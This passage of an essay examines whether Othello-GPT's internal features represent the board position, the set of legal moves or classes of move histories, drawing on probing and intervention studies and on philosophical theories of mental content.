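These results suggest an argument against board content. Training rewards a network only for predicting legal moves. After training, it is most likely to confuse positions that have the same legal moves, and when it gets a board wrong, its mistakes often don't affect which moves are legal. The argument concludes that its states are about the set of legal moves, and that the rest of the board comes from the researchers' description.

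The D-IB figures support this argument less than they seem to. If the transformer grouped positions purely by their legal moves, its score would be near 0 for pairs with the same legal moves and near 1 for the others. The actual scores, 0.458 and 0.625, are much closer together. The overall score of 0.624 is almost the same as the score for pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves can have made up only about 1% of comparisons. Nearly all the confusion was therefore between positions with different legal moves, which the argument does not explain.

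Random labels are also a strange test of whether a network represents the board. A network that represents it square by square will have similar representations for two boards that differ by one disc, so if it learns the label of one, it will tend to give the other the same label. This is usually a sensible way to generalise, but it lowers D-IB because the ideal learner for this test treats all positions as unrelated. Positions with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common, which could by itself produce the gap between 0.458 and 0.625. Comparing pairs that differ on the same number of squares would help to check this.

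Three other tasks from the same study have labels that depend on the board in a more natural way. Pretraining improved the transformer's accuracy on all of them:

| Task | Untrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether Black has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The first task depends on every disc, including those that don't affect the next move. Pretraining would help little on this task if the network had kept only the legal moves.

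Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better bias scores also did better on these tasks, but the correlations they publish are unsigned. They summarise the two scores as a ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which should be higher for better networks. Correlations between this ratio and accuracy, recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, are almost the same size as the published ones but negative. The correlation for the edge task is about −0.96, largely because the untrained RNN has a ratio of about 23 and the lowest accuracy on that task. So the three tasks do not confirm that the bias scores measure knowledge of the board.

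The recurrent networks give another reason to doubt that a low score means a network's states fail to distinguish two positions. An RNN or LSTM cannot reread the list, so if its state after C5 were the same as its state after D6, it would later make mistakes. The pretrained RNN's top choice was legal 99.2% of the time and the LSTM's 99.6%, so their states must preserve most such distinctions. Yet their D-IB scores for positions with the same legal moves were only 0.521 and 0.519, not far above the transformer's 0.458.

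Fine-tuning changes the network, and the features that are easiest to link to a new label may not be the ones the original network uses to find its moves. The last layer has to produce the legal moves, so information about them is probably easy to reach there, even if earlier layers worked them out from a board. The results also depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning. When the number of labelled examples increased from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853 and its R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578.

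The low R-IB has a similar explanation. C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5 end with different moves, so the network starts processing the last move with different vectors. Traces of that difference can remain even when the board features are identical, and fine-tuning can use them. The score suggests that the activations contain more than the position, but it doesn't show that the network's move predictions depend on the extra information. In the 2024 test, the random-game network's predictions nearly always agreed after transpositions.

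### Discs that do not matter yet

Many errors in a reconstructed board leave the legal moves unchanged, so the wrongly reconstructed boards need to be compared with boards that have the same number of random errors. When only H8 is empty, for example, an error on a randomly chosen disc has at least a two-in-three chance of leaving the legal moves unchanged. The reconstructions would support the legal-move argument only if their errors preserved the legal moves more often than the random errors did.

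One could also check how many moves ahead an incorrect board still works for finding legal moves. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) compares a real chess position with a reconstructed one by comparing the sequences of m moves that are legal from each. With m = 1, this compares only the sets of legal moves, and a larger m brings it closer to comparing every possible continuation. If each random legal move in the real game is also legal on the reconstructed board with probability p, a whole sequence is legal there with probability of about pᵐ. With p = 0.99, that is 74% for 30 moves, so small errors in next-move legality can become large over longer sequences.

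Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested whether a network represents discs less accurately when they don't affect which moves are currently legal. They trained a six-layer transformer on 5.12 million random games and called an occupied square useful if flipping its disc would change the current legal moves. Linear probes read useful squares more accurately than useless ones in every layer, and the gap grew in deeper layers. But the probes still read useless squares better than chance.

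To explain this, Rofin and colleagues divided the training signal into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the very next move. A second part, pre-caching, comes from later predictions that draw on the current vector through attention. The third comes from circuit sharing: the network uses the same parameters at every point in the list, so a calculation it learns because it helps at move 30 also runs at move 10. They then retrained the network from the same starting point and estimated how much each part pushed it towards its final representation of a square. These are the 95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units:

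| Part of the training signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two are positive. These estimates come from one training run and only the 16 central squares, so their exact sizes may not carry over to other networks. Still, the result explains why a network would favour the discs that matter now, as Vafa and colleagues found, without discarding the rest. Circuit sharing could even preserve information about discs that will never matter again.

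The importance of pre-caching outside Othello is less clear. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) found clear evidence of it in an artificial task, but the results in language models mostly fitted a simpler explanation, that features useful for the next token also happen to help with later ones.

The near-perfect probe scores for Othello-GPT also suggest that the network keeps more than the legal moves. The probes make so few errors that they must correctly read most of the discs that don't affect which moves are currently legal. *From States to Dynamics* uses linear probes to distinguish three kinds of illegal move: moves to occupied squares, moves that trap no discs, and moves that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn. The set of legal moves does not contain these distinctions, since it excludes all three kinds equally.

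The model may not use everything a probe can read from it. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer in which all the predicted moves were correct with the first layer in which the probe read the whole board correctly. From around move 30, the moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, so the network must have some way of finding legal moves without first working out the whole board. They suggest that it contains several circuits. If so, some of its states could be about the position while others are about legal moves.

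*MetaOthello* also gives some evidence that board features depend on which moves the discs make legal. In a variant with the same rule for legal moves but different flips, the probe directions closely matched those for ordinary Othello, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. In the variant that deletes trapped discs and has a different rule for legal moves, the similarity was about 0.67. But that variant also has a different starting position, so the legality rule may not explain the lower similarity.

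### One edit, two games

An intervention could test the legal-move argument more directly. Take the openings C5 and D6 and make the same edit to both, changing D5 from black to white:

| Opening | White's legal moves | White's legal moves after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | C4, C6, E6 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| D6 | C4, C6, E6 | C4, D3, D7, E6, F5 |

If the network's states contained only the legal moves, they would be the same after both openings, and the edit would produce the same predictions in both games. If they contain the board, B5 should become likely in the first game and D7 in the second. Researchers could repeat this with thousands of pairs of positions from later in the game, where the model can't rely on memorised openings.

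The existing edits suggest that Othello-GPT would pass. To predict B5 after the edit, the network needs the information that C5 is black, which the original legal moves do not reveal. The very low error rates after edits would be hard to achieve without such information. But the published averages don't isolate pairs of games with the same legal moves, and in a longer game, later layers might get the missing information from the vectors for earlier moves. To rule out that possibility, researchers could copy the latest move's vector from one game into the other before making the edit. If the predictions then followed the board of the game that supplied the vector, the vector itself would contain more than the legal moves.

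A harder test would use discs whose colours can no longer affect which moves are legal. Near the end of a game, researchers could erase a different disc from the network's internal board, choosing one whose empty square would be a legal move only if those discs had the right colours. If the network's predictions followed the colours, it would be keeping and using more of the position than it needs to find legal moves. If the predictions did not depend on the colours, the network might be tracking only the parts of the position that can still affect play.

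## Whether a board computed by many local rules is one representation

Othello-GPT cannot work out the position the way a player does. A player updates the board after each move, starting from the result of the previous update. Over a full game this means applying the update rule U about 60 times in a row, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, numbered 0 to 7 in studies of its inner workings.

Each layer can use only the previous layer's vectors. Suppose layer 4 finished the board for move 19. Layer 5 could then use that board to finish the one for move 20, layer 6 could finish move 21 and layer 7 could finish move 22, but no layer would be left for move 23. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating a board this way would take as many layers as the longest game has moves. The network therefore has to build each board largely from unfinished versions of earlier ones.

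### Empty squares and flipped discs

Empty squares are easy to compute, because the network only needs to register which squares appear in the list of moves. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes the mechanism. Each layer has 2,048 neurons, units that become active in response to particular patterns. For each of the 60 playable squares, one neuron in layer 0 is active only when a player has just placed a disc there. Attention heads in the same layer bring in information about earlier moves. One attends mainly to the previous move, another to the move before that, and others to all the earlier moves of one player. The note traces the first two paths in detail, but its account of the longer ones is a conjecture.

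Nanda and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the network's weights. They compared what the first layer's attention heads write about a played square with the probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite directions.

Colours are harder, because they depend on the order of the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses the flipped-disc information their probe had found. They chose one of the flipped discs at random, subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations, and compared the predictions with the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486. The feature therefore affects the predictions, but less than the colour features do, since editing a colour directly removed nearly all the errors.

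A record of flips is the difference between one board and the next. A program that stores a board and updates it would obviously compute this, but Nanda and colleagues call it unexpected in a network that cannot work that way. Jim Maar (2025) suggests a use for the record in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*. He proposes that attention heads copy each disc's colour from the vectors for earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc, and that other neurons then apply the latest flip.

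In one of his examples, the network is processing move 19 and the disc is on D4 (D3 in his numbering, which starts at zero). At first, layer 1 has the disc as "yours". Its attention heads change this to "mine", drawing mostly on move 16, which had flipped the disc. A neuron then marks the disc as flipped again and changes it back to "yours", which is correct. The layer has done something like applying U once, but to a rough version of the previous board.

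Maar tested a simplified version of the copying step on 64,000 games. It gave the same colour as the real attention layers for 81.8% of discs, so he describes it as a rough approximation. He also found that the board in each layer is very accurate up to some point in the game and less accurate after that, as one would expect if the network runs out of steps.

### Many small rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun and colleagues say their best guess is that the network uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also uses a single algorithm. Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang thought that working out the board and the rules was probably the most efficient way for a model to play legally without pure memorisation, which might suggest a short general procedure instead.

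Their main example is a neuron in layer 1 that follows this rule:

If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

A disc played on A4 often traps discs in the column below it. Those discs then belong to whoever played A4, the opponent of the player about to move. The rule doesn't need to check D4, because the centre squares are never empty. But if A4 traps discs only along its row or a diagonal, B4 and C4 can still be "mine".

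*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* follows the neuron through 50 games. In 37, B4 and C4 were both "yours" after A4, so the rule was right about both. In six, B4 or C4 was empty and the neuron stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one of the two discs was "mine" and the neuron wrongly pushed it towards "yours". The network still had the right colours by layer 4 in all seven games.

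No single rule has much effect on the network's representation of the board. In the case the note examines most closely, one neuron's rule accounts for 20% to 25% of a change in how the network represents C4. Two other neurons, which respond to different combinations of moves, shift the representation of discs in that column in the same direction.

Other neurons turn the board into legal moves. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each a line of one or more "yours" discs ending in a "mine" disc. Across 60,000 boards, they found 610 neurons that each almost perfectly detected a group of patterns that make the same move legal. Switching off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5% and hardly changed the probabilities of other squares. Switching them off in layer 7 raised the matching move's probability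 by 15%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the layer 7 neurons lower the probability of some moves so that all legal moves are equally probable.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* used decision trees to look for such rules. Each tree predicts one neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. When the researchers replaced rule-like neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons reduced its accuracy much more.

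In a more precise test, they took each square and switched off the neurons associated with one pattern, such as a particular diagonal. They then compared positions where that pattern made a move to the square legal with positions where a different pattern did.

| Effect on the move's probability | Legal through the chosen pattern | Legal through another pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 |
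| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

The neurons contribute to the patterns their trees describe. But without them, the move still kept at least a tenth of its probability in more than 70% of cases, so the network must have other ways of predicting it.

Maar had less success with the neurons that flip discs. He sorted them by the kind of flip they seemed to detect, then switched off every neuron in a layer except those that matched the current move. In most layers, the model flipped discs no better with those neurons on than with every neuron in the layer off. He treats this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out clear rules, but warns that his code may have had a bug.

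Late in the game, the network also seems to use shortcuts, since it sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Errors on irrelevant squares could explain this, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the test using only the discs needed to make each move legal, and the moves still sometimes came first. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a simple rule such as "empty and surrounded by my discs" may often be enough.

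### Networks that can carry a board forward

Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one move to the next, so in principle they can update a board as a player does. Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent designs (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet) on chess. They trained every network directly on the correct positions, so these are not transcript models. The results show how well each design can learn to track a position, but not whether it would learn to do so from predicting moves.

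All the training games were between people. The tests used other human games and games of random legal moves, including a set cut to the same lengths as the human games. A position counted as exact only if the network got all 64 squares and 11 further labels right, including the two move counters.

| Network | 2 layers, human games | 6 layers, human games | 6 layers, random games cut to human length | 6 layers, full random games |
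|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.4% | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 96.6% | 99.95% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1% | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1% | 99.96% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

The transformer does much worse than the other networks when they have two layers, but about as well when they have six. This fits the idea that a transformer needs more layers to do what a recurrent network can do over successive moves, although the larger networks also have more parameters.

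However, the recurrent networks did not learn the exact update rule. Full random games last about 328 moves on average, counting both players' moves, compared with 69 for the human games. Beyond 500 moves, none of the networks produced a single exact position, though they still got 93% to 97% of the individual labels right. Gated DeltaNet lost most of its accuracy on the move counters but got the whole board right 87.4% of the time. A network can carry a board forward without having a reliable procedure for updating it, so errors outside familiar games are not unique to transformers that use many scattered rules.

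### One algorithm or one shared state?

Scattered rules give a sceptic some good arguments. People often credit a system with a model of the world because they expect it to cope with unfamiliar cases, but a collection of rules may cope only with cases like those that shaped it. The rule about A4 can also be stated entirely in terms of moves, because it depends only on whether A4 was the latest move and whether B4 and C4 are in the list of moves. If every rule were like this and each one directly raised or lowered the probabilities of certain moves, we would not need to mention a board.

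One response is that an algorithm can be hard to recognise when its steps run in parallel. A reader commenting on the post by Lin and colleagues gives the example of a circuit that adds numbers, in which each component performs a simple logical operation that doesn't look like addition. The reader suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. One could generate the 1,036 patterns, because each combines a starting square, one of eight directions and a number of discs to trap, and exactly 1,036 such combinations fit on the board. The rule about A4 is harder to generate this way, because it doesn't check whether the new disc traps anything in the column.

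But content may not require a compact algorithm. Suppose a ship's crew keeps a pin on a chart. One sailor moves it according to the ship's speed, another according to landmarks, and a third corrects for the current. Each uses a rough rule that is sometimes wrong. The pin still represents the ship's position if the crew steers by it. If the sailors instead had no chart and each shouted directions to the helmsman, who followed the average, the ship might stay on course, but nothing would represent its position.

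The question for Othello-GPT is therefore whether its rules meet in a shared state that later processing uses. Several findings suggest that they do:

- Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained on different layers use similar directions, so successive layers appear to revise the board in the same code.
- The decision-tree study removed the directions that a linear probe used to read each square at the end of layer 5, then trained a new probe. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than choosing among the three states at random. The network therefore seems to have one linear code for the board at that point, and not several copies.
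- Trees that predicted neurons' activity from the board features did about as well as trees that used the real board.
- The shared-vector probe in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* still read the board almost perfectly when it described each square by one vector for its row and another for its column. Separate rules for separate squares evidently write to a code with a common structure.

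Editing Othello-GPT's board features also changes its predicted moves to match, so the model resembles the crew with a chart more than the crew without one. The resemblance is imperfect because the late-game shortcuts are more like shouted directions, and because Maar found that the last layer's neurons need surprisingly little of the latest move's vector. When he gave them only that vector as it stood after layer 0, plus whatever layer 7's attention heads brought in, the model's top-ranked move was illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% normally. The heads can still get the board from layer 6, so the model may still use it, but the final step does not depend on a single stored board the way a chess program does.

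Two of the philosophical accounts also separate the state from the procedure that produces it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* distinguishes tracking the state of the world from "principled understanding", which requires a compact circuit in place of memorised facts. It predicts that heuristics exist alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats Othello as a process that updates boards, and considers separately whether the network represents the board at a given time. On either account, Othello-GPT could represent the board even if its bag of heuristics is good evidence that it lacks a general grasp of the rules.

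### A mistake inside a single run

The rule about A4 also provides a possible case of misrepresentation. In one of the 50 games, a player played A4 on the 26th move, and the discs on B4 and C4 both belonged to the player about to move. In layer 2, the probe gave each disc a probability above 0.8 of being "yours". Its output was unclear in layer 3, and in layer 4 it classified both discs as "mine". If the features are about the discs, the network represented these two wrongly in layer 2 and correctly by layer 4.

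Someone who favours proximal content could say that there was no mistake, because the neuron's activity meant only that A4 had just been played and that B4 and C4 were filled, and both were true. This is a reasonable description of the neuron, but a less reasonable one of the features it changes. Many other neurons change the same features in response to different moves, and their combined effects track the colour of the disc.

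A better objection is that the network hadn't finished its computation at layer 2. Someone who adds 7 and 5 and then subtracts 3 gets 12 before reaching 9, and 12 is not a mistaken answer. Perhaps the features in layer 2 are also only an intermediate result, and nothing counts as the network's representation of the board until later layers use it to choose a move.

However, a transformer can also use its unfinished boards when it processes the next move. Layer 3 can then draw on layer 2's vector for A4, but not on the corrected board from layer 4. If Maar is right that attention heads copy colours from earlier moves, they could copy the wrong colours of B4 and C4 before any correction reaches them. The network would then already be using the running total as information about the discs.

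No one has shown that this happened in these games, or even that the neuron caused the wrong readings. Of the seven games in which the neuron pushed a disc the wrong way, only three had a clearly wrong reading in the neuron's layer or a later one. In two others, the wrong reading appeared in layer 0, before the neuron could have any effect. Researchers could switch the neuron off in the three games and check whether the error disappears, and whether the network then gets B4 and C4 right in an earlier layer on the following move.

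## What theories of content say about the board state

In one of the games described above, after a move on A4, Othello-GPT's features briefly marked the discs on B4 and C4 as "yours" when both were "mine". This was a mistake about the discs only if the features are about the discs. A theory of content explains what makes a state about one thing rather than another. Philosophers developed the main theories for brains and simple animals, and each has some answer to the distality problem, which is to explain why a viewer's state is about a cow rather than the pattern the cow makes on the retina. Theories that agree that the viewer's state is about the cow can still disagree about whether Othello-GPT's features are about the discs.

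### Information

Informational theories start from reliable correlation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives Fred Dretske's strict definition, on which a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p given that state is 1, under suitable background conditions. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability of p. Board features come close to the strict standard, since linear probes classify nearly every square correctly.

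But the features carry just as much information about the history class, because each reachable position has exactly one class of move lists that lead to it. A theory based only on probabilities therefore gives no basis for choosing between the position and the history class as what the features represent.

Dretske appealed to constancy in perception, such as the way a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches. The visual state carries information about the ball's size but not about any one image on the retina. Similarly, a board feature that stays the same when different move orders reach the same position cannot be about the exact list of moves. But it could still be about a long disjunction of all the move lists that reach that position.

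Dretske also replied to this objection, arguing that an animal that can learn may always pick up new signs of the same thing. A dog that recognises its owner by sight may later learn the sound of the owner's car. The owner stays the same while the disjunction of stimuli keeps changing, so the owner is the better candidate for what the dog's state is about.

This reply doesn't help with Othello-GPT, which stops learning when its training ends. From then on, a fixed set of move lists produces each state of the D5 feature. Researchers could change that by training the network further on a second notation with new tokens. If move lists in the new notation produced the old board features, the features would not be about particular tokens, but they could still be about classes of moves, whatever the notation.

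Jerry Fodor's theory gives a clearer answer, and it favours the moves. Goldstein and Levinstein explain the theory with a painted mule that someone mistakes for a zebra. The person's zebra concept is about zebras because mules trigger it only because zebras do, while zebras would trigger it even if mules didn't. If the rules of Othello changed, the network would respond to moves as before, but its features would no longer match the positions. If it stopped responding to moves, it would lose track of the positions too. The features' connection with positions therefore depends on their connection with moves, so on Fodor's theory they represent moves.

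The same reasoning would make a viewer's visual state about retinal patterns, so the difficulty applies to Fodor's theory in general, not just to Othello-GPT. The reasoning also ignores training. If researchers retrained the network under the new rules, its responses to moves would probably change until the features matched the new positions. Over the course of retraining, the features' connection with moves therefore depends on their connection with positions.

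### What the state is for

On teleological theories, a state's content depends on its function, meaning what evolution or learning shaped it to do. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection that gives a network's states functions, because it keeps the parameters that reduce the loss. They see no reason why it should matter that training adjustments, unlike mutations, are not random. Their argument doesn't show whether any of the states' functions concerns a board.

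According to Karen Neander, a perceptual state is about whatever the system has the function of producing that state in response to. A toad's state is about small, dark, moving things, because toads that responded to such things caught more flies. The toad also responds to patterns on its retina, but only as a means of responding to the moving thing, which is how Neander explains why the content is distal.

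Neander's theory requires an internal state to be caused by what it represents. The current position did not cause the moves that the network has read, so under a strict application of the theory, the board features are not about the current position.

In *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018), Peter Schulte argues that Neander's answer does not secure distal content, and he gives constancy a larger role. Roughly, to represent a distal object, a perceptual system must have mechanisms that keep its state tied to that object while the stimulation varies. Othello-GPT has something similar, since its many local rules usually produce the same board from different move orders. But unlike a ball, which causes its many images on the retina, a position does not cause the lists of moves that lead to it.

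The overheard recipe suggests that a state can be about something that did not cause it. Goldstein and Levinstein borrow a similar example from Dennis Stampe, in which a fall in air pressure causes both a storm and the barometer reading that represents the storm. One could object that the barometer represents only the pressure, and that people infer the storm from it. This is plausible partly because pressure sometimes falls without a storm. In Othello, a given sequence of moves always produces the same position, so the barometer example does not settle whether a model represents the board.

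Ruth Millikan avoids the causal problem by defining a state's content in terms of the part of the system that uses the state. The content is the condition that must hold for that part to do its job in the way that explains its past success. A frog's digestive system needs food, not dark specks, so the frog's state is about food.

In Othello-GPT, the later layers use the board features to predict the next move. Suppose a feature marks D5 as "mine". If C5 is "yours" and B5 is empty, the feature helps make B5 a likely move. If D6 is "yours" and D7 is empty, it does the same for D7. No single move is legal in all the games where the feature is useful, but in all of them the disc on D5 belongs to the player about to move. Millikan's theory therefore gives a good reason to say that the feature represents the state of the square rather than the set of legal moves.

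It does less to rule out a class of move histories as the content, because "the moves so far are ones that leave D5 mine" is true in the same games as "D5 is mine". Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that Millikan also requires a mapping between internal states and external states of affairs. The board features map onto positions, but it is still disputed whether an abstract position is external in the relevant sense.

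### Exploited correspondence

A structural correspondence maps internal states to outside things and preserves the relations among them. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Some models of route planning use these connections to find a short path while the rat is not moving along it.

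In Nicholas Shea's theory, published in 2018, such a correspondence can give a state its content only if the system exploits it. Williams applies the theory to language models, without discussing Othello-GPT, and divides exploitation into two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity:** the system's processing must respond to the internal relations.
- **Relevance to success:** how well the system does its task must depend on how closely the internal relations match the outside ones.

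Williams illustrates the first condition with Shea's example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Their shades might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them, so they represent nothing.

The experiments on Othello-GPT mostly edit the features of single squares, whereas causal sensitivity concerns relations between features. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* suggests one such relation. It plots the probe directions in two dimensions, where neighbouring squares lie close together and the rows and columns form a grid. This arrangement was not inevitable, because an ordinary program can store neighbouring squares far apart in memory.

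The paper acknowledges that nobody has shown that the network uses this grid. The plot comes from layer 7, near the end of the network, and Hazineh and colleagues found that changing the board in the last two layers of their network did not affect its moves. To test this, an experiment would need to distort the grid while leaving every square readable. If the predictions stayed the same, the grid would play no part in producing them.

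A better candidate is the relation between features that feed into the same neuron. Some neurons detect lines of discs that make a move legal, so the network combines the features for squares that lie on a line. The network's processing is clearly sensitive to this relation. The match between this relation and lines on the board also matters, because a neuron that combined features for squares from different lines would support illegal moves.

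Williams uses the training history to determine what counts as success. For a model trained only to predict text, success means giving high probability to what comes next, whether or not it is true. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people had not yet heard. A model that continued "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would still predict the text correctly.

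In random Othello games, success means predicting the legal moves. In chess, Karvonen's edits show that success depends on the network's internal board matching the real one, because deleting a piece from the internal board led the network to make more illegal moves in the actual game.

### Comparing rival correspondences

Williams argues that showing a correspondence matters is not enough, because a rival correspondence might matter more. He proposes changing the activations so that they match one rival more or less closely while their match with the other stays the same, and then comparing the effects on success. For language, the rivals might be the true pairs of countries and capitals and the pairs that occur together most often in text. These pairs differ where people mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

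In Othello, the test rules out some rivals to the real board. After the opening C5, D5 is black on the real board but would be white on a board where discs never flip. A network whose features matched the second board would predict three illegal replies for White and miss the legal reply C6. So success at predicting legal moves depends on matching the real board rather than this rival.

Williams adds in a footnote that the rivals must not correspond perfectly, which is a problem when they are the position and the history class. If an edit produces a board that a game can reach, the features match the position if and only if they match the history class, so the experimenter cannot change one match without changing the other. The features can match one without the other only on boards that no game can reach.

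This problem may be partly solvable, because two sets can match item by item while the relations among their items differ. The natural measure of distance between two positions is the number of squares on which they differ, and between two lists of moves it is the number of moves. C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5 differ in two of their three moves but lead to the same board. Researchers could edit the features towards boards that differ from the real one by the same number of squares but by different numbers of moves, and check which distance better predicts the loss of legal moves. Distance in squares would probably predict it better, because legality depends on discs along lines. A defender of history classes could then measure the distance between classes by squares as well, but that measure would rely on the structure of the position.

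### The case for distal content

Much of the reasoning in favour of distal content fits into one argument:

1. Many different move lists put the board features in the same state.
2. The network uses that state to predict the next move.
3. Its predictions succeed because the state matches the position.
4. A state that meets these conditions is about the position, which is something beyond the input.

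The results on probes, transpositions and edits support the first three premises for the network trained on random games, although that network sometimes finds legal moves in other ways late in the game.

*Mechanistic Indicators* defends similar claims against a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. No variable in such a model stands for a jet stream, yet a well-informed classifier could find jet streams in its output. The paper replies that Othello-GPT's board is linearly readable, arranged like a real board and causally effective. These are reasons to think that the network represents something, but they don't favour the position over the history class, because the same feature is linear and effective under either description.

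The fourth premise is the weakest, as a simpler example shows. Suppose we train a network on strings of brackets in which no bracket closes before it has opened. To predict whether a closing bracket can come next, the network has to track the depth, which is the number of brackets still open:

depth(no brackets) = 0

depth(string followed by an opening bracket) = depth(string) + 1

depth(string followed by a closing bracket) = depth(string) − 1

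Many strings have the same depth. The network could use a state that tracks depth, and its predictions would succeed because the state matched the depth. This case meets all the conditions, but depth seems to be a property of the string, not something beyond it. If so, the fourth premise is false. The argument still shows that the network represents more than particular tokens, but something else must make the content distal.

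Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from an ultimate function that it acquires to do this well. In a footnote, they write that Othello-GPT could be seen as having acquired the function of predicting legal moves on a board. In their view, games have "worlds" of their own, made up of pieces, positions and rules, and are not just part of language. They call this part of their argument speculative and rest their main case on models trained further with feedback.

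On this view, Othello differs from the brackets because people play it on boards, whether or not anyone writes down the moves. But that is a fact about how people play Othello, not about the network. If people used opening and closing brackets to record plates being added to and removed from a stack, the nesting depth would be the number of plates in the stack, and the network would be exactly the same.

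Grindrod doubts that predicting tokens can give a model a function that involves the world. A model could learn to continue texts very well in a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing, and random Othello records are fairly close to such a language. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly describe Othello's rules as a kind of language in which some moves are grammatical and others are not, so they doubt that Othello is enough to show that a model has causal abstractions of physical processes. They still conclude that models playing Othello represent the game environment. The two claims are compatible, since a network could represent a position without representing anything about wood or gravity, but they leave open whether the "environment" is a pattern in the moves.

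### The case against

An opponent of distal content can argue as follows:

1. Content is distal only if it can be correct or incorrect while the input stays the same.
2. Given the rules, the moves determine the position, so the same input cannot make the board content correct in one case and incorrect in another.
3. The board content is therefore not distal.

The first premise fits the example of the plywood cow, where the same retinal pattern can leave the viewer right or wrong.

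Contents that a network computes from its input are a useful test. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The inputs determine this answer, but a network that reached 3 would have the sum wrong. So a state can be incorrect even if its content could not have been different given the same input. The network's state can still vary, because a fault in the computation can produce the wrong one.

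An opponent of distal content can accept this and say that sums are not distal either. The first premise would then be a definition of "distal", under which a position is like a sum in that the network can get it wrong only by miscalculating. This view is coherent, but it doesn't imply that the features are about moves, since the sum of two numbers is neither one of the numbers nor the pair.

However, the definition has an odd consequence for perception. Suppose the laws of nature allowed only cows to produce cow-shaped patterns on the retina. With those laws held fixed, a state about cows could not be right on one occasion and wrong on another with the same input, so the definition would imply that viewers in this world see only patterns. Dretske's strict definition of information requires this kind of reliability, so the premise would prevent anyone from having perfect information about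 anything distal.

The obvious remedy is to let the laws vary. The viewer's state is about cows because it would be wrong if something else produced the same pattern. But then the rules of Othello should be allowed to vary too, and the second premise is no longer true. Take the record "C5" under three rules for trapped discs, with everything else unchanged:

| What happens to a trapped disc | D5 after C5 | White's legal replies |
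|---|---|---|
| It flips | black | C4, C6, E6 |
| It stays as it is | white | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| The player removes it | empty | C4, E6 |

Suppose two people play the version without flips and give their record to a network trained on ordinary Othello. With White to move, the network's feature for D5 represents the disc as "yours", but on their board it is "mine". The input is the same as in an ordinary game, but the feature is now wrong. Unlike the model that still answers "Warsaw", the network also predicts badly, because it predicts C6 and leaves out B5, D3 and F5.

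One could reply that the feature represents the position under ordinary rules, not the position in their game, and is still right about it. Similarly, a clock-sum network that answers 2 is not mistaken about the ordinary sum, 14. This reply is good if the content is an abstract position, because the rules partly define the position, but it is less convincing if the content is the arrangement of discs on a table. The case against distal content is therefore strongest for abstract positions, and it works only if distal content must be able to vary independently of the input. For physical boards, the second premise is false.

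### Getting the board wrong

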